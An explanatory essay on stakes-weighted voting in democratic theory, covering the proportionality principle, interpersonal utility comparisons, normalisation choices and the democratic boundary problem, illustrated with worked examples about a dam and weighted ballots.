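# Who decides how much each person has at stake when votes are weighted by stakes

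## What does it mean to weight votes by stakes, and why do it?

Stakes-weighted voting is a proposal from democratic theory to give people more voting weight the more they have at stake in a decision. A person's stake is how much better or worse off she would be under one option than another, and her voting weight is the number her vote is multiplied by, which in an ordinary election is one for everyone. Under stakes-weighted voting, a woman who may lose her house to a new road would have more say over the road than a man who will drive on it twice a year. No democracy elects its government this way. Companies come closer, since shareholders usually have votes in proportion to the shares they hold.

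### From a say for everyone to a weighted say

The proposal starts from the older all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the principle from a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, the Roman law code, to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1970 thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion that anyone would find. It offers an answer to the boundary problem, the question of who belongs to the group entitled to decide. Arrhenius calls this problem a central issue for democracy in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. National borders are another answer, but a poor one when a war or a dam in one country harms people in another.

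Some critics doubt that the principle has any foundation. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* rejects both equal relations and fairness as reasons to give a person a say in decisions that affect her. The more common complaint is that the principle includes too many people, because almost every decision affects almost everyone a little. Dahl repeated a Latin American friend's half-serious remark that his people should vote in US elections, given what those elections do to his country. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in earnest that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them. The principle would then exclude almost no one, and a shopkeeper in Lima would have the same vote on a school in Ohio as a parent with a child there.

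One possible repair is a threshold, so that everyone whose interests a decision affects beyond a certain point has one vote and everyone else has none. But then a person just over the threshold has as much say as someone who may lose everything, while a person just under it has no say. Fung and Gray describe proportional influence as the "more natural, if less easily implemented" reading. Mark Warren defends a version of it in his chapter for Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). He grants that almost everything has some potential effect on everyone, but argues that a person's claim to inclusion grows with the effect on her fundamental interests, by which he means her chances to develop her abilities and to govern her own life. Food and schooling matter a great deal to those interests, and missing a seat at a new film matters very little. On this view, the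 shopkeeper in Lima still has a say over the school in Ohio, but a very small one.

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey turned this reading into a general rule, the proportionality principle, which says that power over a decision should be proportional to stakes in it. Equal votes are the special case in which stakes are roughly equal, which they think reasonably describes a national election, so they do not present the principle as a break with practice. A person with no stake should have no vote, which is why local people decide local matters. Where only one person has a stake, as in what she thinks or where she lives, she alone should decide, so individual rights and democracy follow from the same principle. They also point out that every election so far has used unequal weights, since members of the electorate get a weight of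 one and everyone else gets zero.

Goodin defends equal votes on related grounds. Representatives decide many matters, and each voter's large and small stakes in them may add up to roughly the same total as everyone else's. Stakes can't balance out this way in a vote on a single matter, so the case for unequal weights is strongest there.

### Respect, autonomy and results

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three arguments for their principle. The first is that equal votes express equal respect only if stakes are equal, which the usual defence of one person, one vote assumes. Where stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people with little to lose overrule people with a great deal to lose, and so fail to respect them equally. Brighouse and Fleurbaey know that plural voting has a bad history. John Stuart Mill wanted extra votes for the educated because he thought they judged better. They find his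 scheme unacceptable because knowing more gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. Giving extra weight to people with a larger stake doesn't imply that they are better judges. Bengtson, in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, likewise argues that when stakes are unequal, unequal weights are compatible with equal relations among the members of a democratic community.

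Proportional weights are harder to accept if they favour the wealthy. A landowner has more property that a decision could damage, so proportional weights might give him more votes. Dahl had the same worry about people who pay more tax. Angell and Huseby (2020) defend proportional weights in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, and answer that the amount of money at risk is not the same as the strength of an interest. A billionaire's loss on one investment among many may matter less than a poor community's loss of a site on which its way of life depends. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. How many would, and how much more they would have, would depend on the assessor, the person, body or machine that determines the stakes.

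The second argument is about autonomy, or control over one's own life. A person has more autonomy when she alone decides what concerns only her. Brighouse and Fleurbaey extend this idea to shared matters, arguing that people have more autonomy when those with larger stakes have a larger say. Angell and Huseby illustrate this with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters greatly to one person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail two to one, and everyone loses on the matter that affects her most. If each person's weight on her own proposal exceeds the combined weight of the other two, all three pass. Everyone gains control in this example because each person has the large stake once. If the same people always have the large stake, weighting gives them more control and everyone else less. The argument then also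 needs the claim that control is worth most to a person where she has most at stake.

The third argument is that unweighted votes can choose the option with the lower total benefit. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, imagine a referendum on taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Renters who might lose their homes make up 10 per cent of residents and would gain 100 units each from the new housing. Homeowners make up the other 90 per cent and would lose 1 unit each. If every vote counts equally, the homeowners win. For every hundred residents, homeowners avoid a total loss of 90 units, while renters miss out on a total gain of 1,000.

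Azrieli (2015), in the preliminary draft *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"*, measures such losses in general as a "price", the share of expected total welfare that a society gives up by using the best rule that treats all voters alike instead of the best rule of any kind. If all voters are equally likely to favour a given option, and each has as much to gain from one option as from the other, the price is zero when stakes are equal and rises as they become more unequal. Without these conditions, the price need not rise with inequality, and Azrieli notes that counterexamples are easy to construct.

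### The theorem

Brighouse and Fleurbaey support the argument from results with a theorem. Write I(x) for the level of a person's interests if the group chooses option x, and I(y) for the level if it chooses y. A function f converts these levels into social value. It is concave, which means that each further unit of interest adds no more value than the unit before, and so it can favour the worse off. For the choice between x and y, a person's voting weight is

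|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

that is, the size of the difference without its plus or minus sign. If everyone votes for the option that serves her interests better, the weighted majority picks the option with the larger total of f(I), summed over all the people.

The choice of f greatly affects the weights. If f is the square root, a person whose interests would rise from 0 to 9 has a weight of 3, while a person whose interests would rise from 16 to 25 has a weight of 1, even though both would gain nine units. If f leaves the levels unchanged, both have a weight of 9.

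The proof is short. Option x beats y if its supporters' weights add up to more than its opponents' weights. Each supporter's weight is what they gain from x rather than y, in units of f, and each opponent's weight is what they lose. So x wins exactly when the total gains exceed the total losses, which is when x has the larger total of f.

A weighted majority therefore ranks options along a single scale and cannot go round in circles, as a simple majority can. Suppose that three people have these interests in three options, and that f leaves the numbers alone:

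| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Bo | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 3 |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so simple majority voting never settles on a winner. This is the Condorcet paradox. When votes are weighted by stakes, A beats B by 9 to 3, B beats C by 3 to 2, and A beats C by 9 to 2. The resulting ranking of A, B, C matches the order of the totals.

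Anna's weight is 8 when the choice is between A and B but only 1 when it is between B and C. The theorem requires a new set of weights for every pair of options, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede may be tedious. Flanigan and colleagues studied what a single weight per voter can guarantee. They measure a voting rule by its distortion, the worst possible ratio between the total welfare of the best option and that of the winner. When voters only rank the options, no rule that avoids chance can limit that ratio. If each voter's weight is the difference in welfare between her best and worst options, plurality voting keeps the ratio no higher than the number of options. With three options, the best could be at most three times as good as the winner. This guarantee is much weaker than the theorem's, but it requires much less measurement.

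Brighouse and Fleurbaey are modest about their result. Economists already knew that voting paradoxes disappear once someone makes interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements about whether one person gains or loses more than another. The theorem builds those comparisons into the voting weights, so a group can use them to share out power, but it doesn't show how to make them. The difficult work is specifying I and f, which has to be done before anybody votes.

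### Ten people and a dam

Ten people vote on a dam. Seven live in the upstream state and would gain 2 units each. Three are foreigners who live downstream and would lose 10 units each. These units measure social value, with f already applied.

| Who votes, and how | For the dam | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream residents only | 7 | 0 | Passes |
| All ten, equal votes | 7 | 3 | Passes |
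| All ten, weighted by stakes | 14 | 30 | Fails |

The project would still pass if the foreigners had unweighted votes, but weighting votes by stakes stops it. The project would leave the ten people 16 units worse off in total.

If the upstream weights stay at 2, the three foreigners outvote the 14 units on the other side only if each has a weight above 14/3, or about 4.67. At a weight of 5 the dam fails by 15 to 14, and at a weight of 4 it passes by 14 to 12. So as long as the ten people vote as expected, whoever sets the foreigners' weight decides whether the dam passes.

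The assessor does not have to be exact. If each foreigner's true loss is 10, any estimate above 4.67 gives the right result, so the assessor would have to miss more than half of the loss to reverse it. Flanigan and colleagues reach a similar general conclusion, that rough estimates of stakes are still much better than none. When the estimates are off by some factor, their bound on distortion worsens by that same factor. But errors can combine. If an assessor puts the upstream gain at 3 instead of 2 and the downstream loss at 6 instead of 10, the dam passes by 21 to 18, even though neither mistake looks outrageous by itself.

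Trivial stakes still matter under weighting, because they add up. Suppose the dam would make electricity slightly cheaper for 20,000 people far away, each of whom would gain a thousandth of a unit. Together they add 20 units to the dam's side, and it passes by 34 to 30. Someone who cares only about total welfare should accept that result. It is less obvious that equal respect is a reason to accept it, since three people lose heavily so that thousands can each save an amount they would never notice. Either way, the assessor now has to find and measure all the small stakes as well as the three large ones.

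The argument from results can also conflict with the other two arguments in the opposite direction, by denying a vote to some people who have a stake. Suppose nobody yet knows what the ten people want, and each is as likely to favour the dam as to oppose it. On Azrieli's formula, equal votes would then lose about 28 per cent of the expected welfare that weighted votes secure. Giving one vote to each of the three foreigners and none to the seven residents would recover almost all of that loss. Fleurbaey and Lojkine (2025), in *Optimal enfranchisement*, prove more generally that if nothing known in advance distinguishes one person's likely opinion from another's, it is best to restrict the vote to those with the highest stakes, and to restrict it further the more concentrated the stakes are. But the seven residents also have something to gain or lose, and the proportionality principle requires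 that everyone with a stake have some power.

### Why size is not enough, and why feeling is not size

According to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, a vote is still needed after the assessor has measured all ten stakes, because a stake measures how much a person would gain or lose, but not which of the two it would be. Suppose that one of the three foreigners farms land that floods every spring, and that he would gain 10 units from a steadier river. All ten stakes are the same as before, so only his vote shows that he would gain from the dam. The dam now passes by 24 to 20, as it should, because total gains exceed total losses by 4.

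The example also shows that a voter's power isn't proportional to their voting weight. When the three foreigners agree, they win however the seven residents vote, so a resident with a fifth of a foreigner's weight has far less than a fifth of a foreigner's chance of changing the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this because, although the theorem requires weights proportional to stakes, they think power must increase with stakes but need not be exactly proportional to them.

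Brighouse and Fleurbaey's defence of the vote works best when circumstances show how much each person has at stake but not what each person wants. The people of a valley clearly have more at stake in its future than strangers do, whatever they want for it. The defence is weaker when someone has measured the stakes carefully. An assessor who puts a downstream stake at 10 units has normally also found out whether it is a gain or a loss, so she could add up the figures without a vote. Voting would still let people correct her mistakes about what serves them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also think that people have an interest in being recognised as agents who run their own lives, which no calculation on their behalf can satisfy.

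Brighouse and Fleurbaey understand interests as human flourishing, which is broader than money and does not consist only of subjective preferences, so a strong feeling does not by itself amount to a large stake. An upstream resident's weight does not rise from 2 to 20 because he longs for the dam as a national monument. Goodin adds a practical reason not to rely on what people report, which is that they will overstate their stakes if larger stakes bring more votes. Interests and feelings are not entirely separate, since Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow that a person's interests depend substantially on her own view of what is best for her. Azrieli instead measures intensity by willingness to pay, one of several rival definitions of a stake.

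Somebody other than the voter therefore has to set the weights, which raises two problems. The first is comparison. To give an upstream resident a weight of 2 and a foreigner a weight of 10, the assessor needs a unit that means the same thing for both. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would take it from a general theory of justice, which specifies whose advantages count and for how much. The second problem is authority. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice, and that using weights built on one theory imposes that theory on everyone before anyone has voted. Their own measure, the degree to which a decision affects a person's interests, also needs someone to apply it, and they acknowledge that an official body might find the data very difficult to gather. Even with perfect data, the seven people upstream and three downstream would still have to accept somebody's right to set the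 downstream weight above or below 4.67.

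## Can one person's stake be compared with another's?

Weights of 2 for each upstream resident and 10 for each foreigner imply that a foreigner would lose five times as much as a resident would gain. People make such interpersonal comparisons every day. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, imagines a cook who makes chocolate crêpes instead of Marmite pâté because one guest finds Marmite revolting, while the guest who loves it would lose only a little. But the orthodox view in economics is that no evidence can settle such a comparison. The economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." He accepted these comparisons as value judgements but denied that they were science.

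### Why choices do not reveal a common unit

Economists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives every option a number so that she chooses the option with the highest number. If her choices are the only evidence, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. A resident who would choose the dam over leaving the river as it is might have utilities of 2 for the dam and 0 for the river, or 2,000 and 0.

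Choices between gambles show more about a person's preferences than a ranking does. Suppose a woman likes oranges best, then bananas, then apples, and doesn't mind whether she gets a banana for certain or a coin toss between an orange and an apple. The banana's utility for her is then halfway between the other two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, they determine her utility function except for its zero and its unit, which are as arbitrary as those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the apple, banana and orange describe the same choices as utilities of 0, 10 and 20.

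Suppose the assessor multiplies one upstream resident's utilities by ten and leaves everyone else's unchanged. In a vote weighted by stakes, her weight rises from 2 to 20, the upstream total rises from 14 to 32, and the dam passes by 32 to 30. No choice she has made or could make would prove the assessor wrong.

List considers an ideal case in which observers can perfectly measure people's facial expressions, heartbeats, brain activity and other reactions. Although it is natural to conclude that two people who react identically gain the same amount, the evidence fits equally well with one of them feeling ten times as much and showing a tenth as much of what she feels. The economist William Stanley Jevons had already noticed this problem. He thought that, for all anyone could tell, one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, as long as it was more sensitive to everything in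 the same ratio.

List calls comparisons underdetermined if the evidence fits several rival answers, and indeterminate if there is also no fact about which answer is right. Someone can accept that comparisons are underdetermined and still believe that one person really would suffer more than another. List thinks neither problem makes comparison impossible, and he supports this with an analogy from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A foreign speaker who says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past might mean a rabbit or an undetached part of a rabbit, and on Quine's account nothing in the speaker's behaviour settles which. Translators can still translate the word because they rely on conventions as well as evidence.

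Collective decisions are harder to make without comparisons between people. Kenneth Arrow, who agreed that such comparisons had no meaning, proved that with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can satisfy four modest conditions. The method must work whatever people prefer, follow a unanimous preference, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and not let one person decide every ranking. List explains that some methods satisfy all four conditions if we can compare how well off people are, how much they gain or lose, or whether they are above or below a shared zero line. Weighting votes by stakes requires at least comparing gains and losses. With only two options, such as the dam and no dam, Arrow's result doesn't apply and equal votes work without any comparison, but they give the foreigners the same weight they would have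 if they stood to lose 2 units each.

### Fixing the unit without proof

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that good scientific method allows such comparisons. If two people have similar preferences and reactions, there is no reason to suppose a hidden difference between them, so an observer should assume that similar situations give them the same utility. A sceptic can reply that there is no scientific reason to assume sameness either. List thinks the assumption is defensible as a convention that keeps theories simple, so long as no evidence counts against it. It helps less in comparing people who want different things and show their feelings differently, such as an office worker upstream and a farmer downstream.

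Harsanyi also pictured the comparison as a choice made by an impartial observer, who chooses as if she had an equal chance of being any of the people affected, with that person's tastes and circumstances. For the dam, she would have a seven in ten chance of gaining 2 units and a three in ten chance of losing 10. She would lose 1.6 units on average, so she rejects the dam. Her calculation illustrates why totals matter, but to do it she must already know the size of each person's gain or loss.

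The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises a related objection in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). An observer might prefer to be Jill rather than Ira because Jill's life is nobler, even if Ira is better off. If the observer prefers to be Ira because she thinks he is better off, her belief explains her preference, so the preference can't be the evidence for the belief. Hausman also sees no evidence for laws that would link people's tastes and the state of the world to an impersonal measure of how well the world satisfies those tastes, though psychology may explain how an upbringing produces certain tastes.

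List's other solution is to choose two reference states and stipulate that moving from one to the other is worth the same to everybody. Suppose the ten people agree that moving from severe deprivation to having plenty is worth 100 units to anyone. The assessor then asks each person which gamble between these two states would be as good as life with the dam, and which would be as good as life without it. A foreigner might say that life without the dam is as good as a 60 per cent chance of plenty, and life with it as good as a 50 per cent chance, so he would lose 10 units if the dam were built. A resident who answers 70 per cent without the dam and 72 per cent with it would gain 2 units.

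This method produces the kind of number needed for voting weights. List allows the reference states to differ from person to person, since people need different things to have plenty. But the 100 units come from a moral decision to treat everyone's step as equal, which no observation could confirm. The answers also reflect how people feel about risk. If the foreigner hates gambling, he may report different percentages from a bolder neighbour who would suffer just as much from losing the river.

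Hausman derives a common unit differently, starting from the theory that a person's well-being consists in getting what she prefers, whatever she feels about it. An observer who knows only how each person ranks the options can tell only whether someone is at the top of her ranking, at the bottom or somewhere in between. Counting the options above and below a given one doesn't help, because there is no right way to count options, and there are infinitely many once gambles are included. But if preferences among gambles give each person a utility scale with a definite top and bottom, Hausman thinks the only correct comparison sets everyone's top at 1 and everyone's bottom at 0.

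Others had defended this zero-one rule as fair to people, but Hausman derives it from the theory itself. A person at the bottom of her own ranking gets nothing of what she prefers, so two people at the bottom can't differ in how much they get. Each person's scale covers everything she has ever conceived of, so people who can imagine greater bliss come out worse off. If the foreigners had such vivid imaginations that each lost only 4 per cent of his scale to the dam instead of 10, while each resident still gained 2 per cent of hers, the dam would pass by 14 to 12. Hausman finds such results ethically unacceptable. He concludes that well-being can't simply be the satisfaction of preferences, because morality needs comparisons and this theory gives the wrong ones. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a critical note on Hausman, replies that his arguments for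 the zero-one rule fail. She adds that if unacceptable comparisons were enough to refute a theory of well-being, they might also undermine other plausible theories.

### How a normalisation can decide the vote

Hausman's rule is a normalisation, a rule that puts different people's utility scales into a common unit. A simpler version looks only at the options on the ballot and gives everyone 1 for the best and 0 for the worst. Hausman rejects this version. In the dam example, where the ballot has two options, it would give every resident and every foreigner a stake of exactly 1, so their votes would count equally and the dam would pass by 7 to 3. Flanigan and colleagues point out that much of the mathematical work on voting also assumes normalised utilities, and so in effect assumes that everyone has an equal stake.

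With a third option on the list, reasonable normalisations can disagree about the winner. Suppose that fifteen voters have these utilities, each group's on a scale of its own:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight voters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.471 |
| Seven voters | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.408 |

The vote is between A and B. One normalisation gives every voter the same range, which is the distance between their best and worst options. All fifteen voters already have a range of 1, and A and B are each voter's best and worst options, in either order, so every vote has a weight of 1 and A wins by 8 to 7.

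Another normalisation gives every voter the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a voter's utilities from their mean. The assessor divides each voter's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The gap between A and B becomes 1/0.471, or about 2.12, for each of the eight, and 1/0.408, or about 2.45, for each of the seven. B now wins by about 17.15 to 16.97.

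Both rules sound fair, because equal ranges give everyone the same swing between best and worst, and equal variances take account of every option, including those in the middle. The seven voters gain weight under the second rule because they find C middling. This makes their utilities less spread out, so the assessor stretches their scale to compensate. None of this is evidence that they care more about the choice between A and B.

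C's influence is also odd, since nobody is voting on it. If the assessor removes C from the list, A wins by 8 to 7 under both rules. If C stays and the variances are equal, B wins only when the seven value C at more than 0.375 and less than 0.625. So a person who decides which options belong on the list can decide the vote without directly changing any weight. Under a third common rule, which scales each voter's utilities to add up to 1, A wins by much more, 8 to 4.67.

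### What should a stake measure?

*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* puts the question of what to compare before the question of whether anyone can compare it. Preferences are only one candidate. List's doubts are about utility as something a person experiences. Incomes, or access to health care and education, raise no such puzzle in principle, he notes, but they may not be what matters.

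Stakes are easiest to compare in money, but the comparison is often misleading. Suppose the dam raises each resident's annual income of $50,000 by $1,000 and cuts each foreigner's annual income of $1,000 by $500. In dollars, the seven residents gain 7,000 and the three foreigners lose 1,500, so the dam passes. As shares of income, each resident gains 2 per cent and each foreigner loses 50 per cent, so the dam fails by 150 to 14. Asking people what they would pay for their preferred outcome doesn't solve the problem, because the foreigners have little money to offer. Flanigan and colleagues raise this objection to schemes that sell votes. Poorer voters may value a given sum more highly and therefore buy fewer votes, so the scheme underestimates their stakes.

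Measuring the strength of preferences avoids this bias but runs into all the difficulties about units. Researchers still propose models for it, and Gandjour (2024) analyses some of them in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*.

Angell and Huseby base stakes on autonomy. To measure how much a decision affects a person, they would count the interests it affects and consider how important each is to her and how much the decision changes it, relative to the decision's effects on other people. They would leave out offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. Unused options can also count, because a person may need them if she changes her plans. An assessor can observe much of this, but must still decide how many higher incomes upstream equal the loss of a river that supports a whole way of life.

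Brighouse and Fleurbaey leave the decision about how much each person has at stake to a theory of justice, which defines a person's advantage. If f is the square root, their weights, |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, depend not only on the size of gains and losses but also on how well off people are and where the scale begins. For example, a rise from 0 to 9 gets three times the weight of a rise from 16 to 25. If the assessor starts the scale 16 units lower, the same two changes become rises from 16 to 25 and from 32 to 41, and the first gets only about 1.3 times the weight of the second, even though neither person's life is different. The theory of justice therefore must specify the zero point of the scale as well as what counts as a gain.

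Angell and Huseby object that this definition gives weight to the wrong people. In their example, one person's life plans depend crucially on a decision, but she already has everything justice entitles her to. Another person is barely affected but has slightly less than justice entitles him to. According to Angell and Huseby, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the second person the larger stake, because they measure a stake by the gap between what a person has and what she ought to have. If this gap were the same for both people, their stakes would be equal, however differently the decision affected them.

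The formula compares a person's situation under one option with her situation under the other, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe stakes as the impact of decisions on advantage. Suppose justice entitles each person to 64 units. A woman has 64 and would rise to 100 if the proposal passed, while a man has 49 and would rise to 50. If f is the square root, her weight is 10 − 8, or 2, and his is about 0.07, so she has roughly 28 times his weight. If he also had 64 units and would rise to 65, his weight would be about 0.06, still far below hers. A person whom the decision doesn't affect has a weight of zero, however unjustly society treats him.

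The misreading is understandable, since Brighouse and Fleurbaey also discuss giving more power to the poor and making political weight depend on wealth or income, which sounds like weighting people by their position. A weaker form of the objection still holds. With the square root, a rise from 0 to 1 and a rise from 100 to 121 both have a weight of 1, so one unit for a destitute person counts as much as 21 for someone well off. Giving more priority to the worse off would widen this difference, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow any finite degree of priority. But Angell and Huseby can't easily press this objection, because they too think that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They leave open how much more, so an assessor using their measure would also have to decide that.

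### How exact must the comparison be?

The economist Amartya Sen argued that the assessor can often compare people's stakes despite these disagreements, because she doesn't always need one correct rate of exchange between people. He asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Nobody needs an exact unit to answer no. Sen proposed partial comparability, under which people agree only on a range of acceptable exchange rates between their utilities. One option ranks above another if it has the larger total at every rate in the range. If some rates favour one option and some the other, the two remain unranked.

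In the dam example, the exchange rate is the number of upstream units that one downstream unit is worth. The residents gain 14 upstream units in total and the foreigners lose 30 downstream units, so the dam fails at any rate above 14/30, or about 0.47.

| Range of acceptable rates | Downstream loss, in upstream units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3 | 15 to 90 | Fails at every rate |
| 0.25 to 3 | 7.5 to 90 | Unsettled |
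| 0.1 to 0.4 | 3 to 12 | Passes at every rate |

In the first row, the highest rate is six times the lowest and people still agree on the result. If they accept every positive rate, they can rank one option above another only when it is better for someone and worse for nobody, so they cannot settle a dispute in which some people gain and others lose. Individual scales might also be wrong. If each of the ten might be too large or too small by its own factor, the dam still fails as long as no factor exceeds about 1.46. With larger errors, the result could change if the assessor overestimated all the foreigners' stakes and underestimated all the residents'.

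The result between A and B is much more sensitive to the rate used to compare people's stakes. B wins if a unit for each of the seven is worth more than 8/7, or about 1.14, of a unit for each of the eight. Equal ranges set that rate at 1, so A wins, while equal variances set it at about 1.15, so B wins. The vote therefore can't be settled if both rates are allowed.

Sen's approach shifts some of the argument to where the range should start and end. If the upstream government persuades the assessor to lower the minimum rate from 0.5 to 0.45, the dam's defeat is no longer certain, and people need a rule for undecided cases. The foreigners win if that rule is to leave the river alone, and the residents win if it is to count everyone's vote equally.

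Flanigan and colleagues study the same problem for elections with any number of options. In their model, each voter has a utility of zero or more for every option and ranks the options honestly. The voting rule uses only these rankings and one number per voter, her stake, and weights her vote in proportion to it. They assume that a true total of utilities exists, so their theorems are about missing information and don't resolve Robbins's objection. Their approach has the advantage of needing only one rough number per voter, which is much easier to find than a full set of utilities. For example, officials can see that wheelchair ramps matter most to wheelchair users without knowing how each resident values every possible design.

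Even expressing a stake as a single number involves a choice about what to measure. If one voter has utilities of 1, 1 and 0 and another has utilities of 1, 0 and 0, their stakes are equal when the assessor measures the range, but the first voter's stake is twice the second's when the assessor adds the utilities up. Under plurality voting weighted by exact ranges, the distortion, which is the ratio between the best option's welfare and the winner's, never exceeds the number of options. This is close to the best that a rule without chance can do, because the distortion of any such rule can reach at least the number of options minus one, however it defines a stake.

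For example, a town might be choosing between a park, a library and a pool. Half the voters rank the park first, the library second and the pool last, and the other half rank them in the reverse order. Everyone has the same stake, so weighting the votes changes nothing. The voters might all value the library as much as their first choice, which would make it worth twice as much to the town as either alternative, or they might not value it at all. The ballots and stakes are the same in both cases, so a rule that picks the library risks choosing something worthless, while a rule that picks the park or the pool risks getting only half the possible welfare.

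Flanigan and colleagues also find that weighting votes by stakes does not improve the worst case of most other popular rules that don't use chance. Any such rule that can elect an option nobody ranks first still has unlimited distortion. A rule that picks the winner by a carefully designed lottery does better, since its distortion grows only with the square root of the number of options. When the number of options rises from 25 to 100, the bound on distortion doubles for the lottery and quadruples for plurality voting.

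Rough estimates weaken these guarantees at most in proportion to the error, because doubling a voter's estimated stake has the same effect on the election as doubling all of her utilities. If the assessor overestimates some voters' stakes relative to others' by up to a factor of δ, the error inflates the total welfare of any option by at most a factor of δ. With three options and stakes known only to within a factor of ten, the guarantee for plurality voting weakens from 3 to 30. That is a poor guarantee, but it describes the worst case, and ordinary elections may go much better.

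The result is stronger with two options, because exact weights always choose the better one. Even with errors of up to δ, the winning option has at least 1/δ of the better option's total. If each person's worse outcome counts as zero, rejecting the dam is worth 30 units and building it is worth 14. The dam can therefore pass by mistake only if the assessor overestimates some stakes relative to others by a factor of at least 30/14, or about 2.14. This ratio, too, depends on the starting point. If everyone had 100 more units under both options, the totals would be 1,030 and 1,014. The same mistake would then look trivial as a ratio, although it would still leave the ten people 16 units worse off in total.

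No one seems to have directly extended these error bounds in 2025 or 2026. Fleurbaey and Lojkine's 2025 result is about how to use information about stakes and doesn't make that information easier to get.

An assessor can also be off by 2.14 only if there is a true figure. If List's sceptic is right that no such figure exists, δ can still stand for the spread between the highest and lowest weights that anyone can reasonably defend, and the arithmetic is the same. An assessor who can defend any foreign weight from 5 to 15 knows that the dam proposal should fail. If the range is 3 to 15, she doesn't know whether it should, and better measurement won't help her if the disagreement is about justice.

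## Who may set the weights, and does that question ever end?

Even if everyone agreed that each foreigner would lose 10 units from the dam, somebody would still need the authority to multiply the foreigners' votes by 10. If the people concerned voted on the weights, which is the natural democratic answer, somebody would first have to settle who votes and how much each vote counts. Political theorists met a simpler version of this problem when they asked who should have a vote at all.

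### The boundary problem

In 1998, voters in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement in two referendums, while the British government acted for the people of Great Britain. Arrhenius uses the case to show that committed democrats can disagree about who should decide. An old-style unionist would have preferred a referendum of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have rejected both electorates as gerrymandered, because he disputed the border used to define them. To settle the dispute by a referendum on which electorate to use, the two would first have had to agree on who could vote in it.

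The political theorist Frederick Whelan set out this boundary problem in 1983 and used it against the all-affected principle. Suppose that only the people whom a decision affects may vote on it. Someone must first decide who those people are. If that earlier decision must also be democratic, the people it affects should make it, and someone must first decide who they are. Whelan called this "a regression from which no procedural escape is possible". He concluded that democracy can't be the only source of legitimate government, because a group has to exist before it can vote. Goodin (2007) treated the problem as one of constituting the demos, the body of people entitled to take part. Miller (2020) restates it in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*. A democracy needs a rule about who may take part, but it can't adopt that rule by its own procedures, and if another democratic body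 adopts it, someone has to choose that body's members.

Some theorists accept that the problem has no solution, and Miller describes two ways they can respond. The conservative response is to keep existing states, since any new border would be as arbitrary as the old one. The radical response is to leave every border permanently open to challenge, especially from people it excludes. Miller thinks the conservatives overlook cases in which new borders allowed democracies to work better, and that the radicals endanger democracy, which needs a fairly stable group of people to make coherent decisions over time.

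Arrhenius points out that giving everyone a vote would not end the regress, because nothing guarantees that each step will involve more people than the last. All ten people in the dam example could vote on who is entitled to decide about the dam, and decide by 7 to 3 that only upstream residents are. The foreigners, who took part in that vote, would then have no say in the vote on the dam itself.

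### How weights change the regress

Membership can be extended until it includes everyone, but weights have no such natural limit, because only their ratios matter. Doubling every weight changes no result, and giving everyone the highest weight makes the votes equal again. One person, one vote is therefore also a choice of weights, and somebody must choose the weights before any vote can begin.

Suppose the ten people first vote on whether a foreigner's weight should be 2 or 10, while a resident's stays at 2. They then vote on the dam with the weights they chose. Each person wants the weight that will get her the result she prefers.

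| How the first vote counts people | Vote on a foreigner's weight | Vote on the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 2 wins by 7 to 3 | Passes by 14 to 6 |
| By stakes | 10 wins by 30 to 14 | Fails by 30 to 14 |

The ten choose whichever weights they start with, whether equal or 2 and 10. Adding more stages doesn't change this. A vote on how to count the vote on the weights would again end 7 to 3 with equal weights or 30 to 14 with unequal ones, because at every stage people are choosing between the dam and the river as it is.

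The first vote on the weights can also turn a small difference in the initial weight into a large one, without correcting the initial choice. If the foreigners start with a weight of 5, they have just enough to win, as in the vote on the dam itself, and they raise their weight to 10. If they start with 4, they lose and their weight falls to 2.

The ten need not vote so selfishly. If three of the seven residents voted for the weight they believed accurate, and judged the foreigners' loss correctly, the ten would set a foreigner's weight at 10 by 6 equal votes to 4. The dam would then fail even if all seven residents voted for it. A two-round vote, such as the one the philosopher David Heyd and the economist Uzi Segal have proposed, can therefore produce a different result from a single equal vote, but only if enough people judge others' stakes fairly when doing so is against their own interests.

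### Rules that choose themselves

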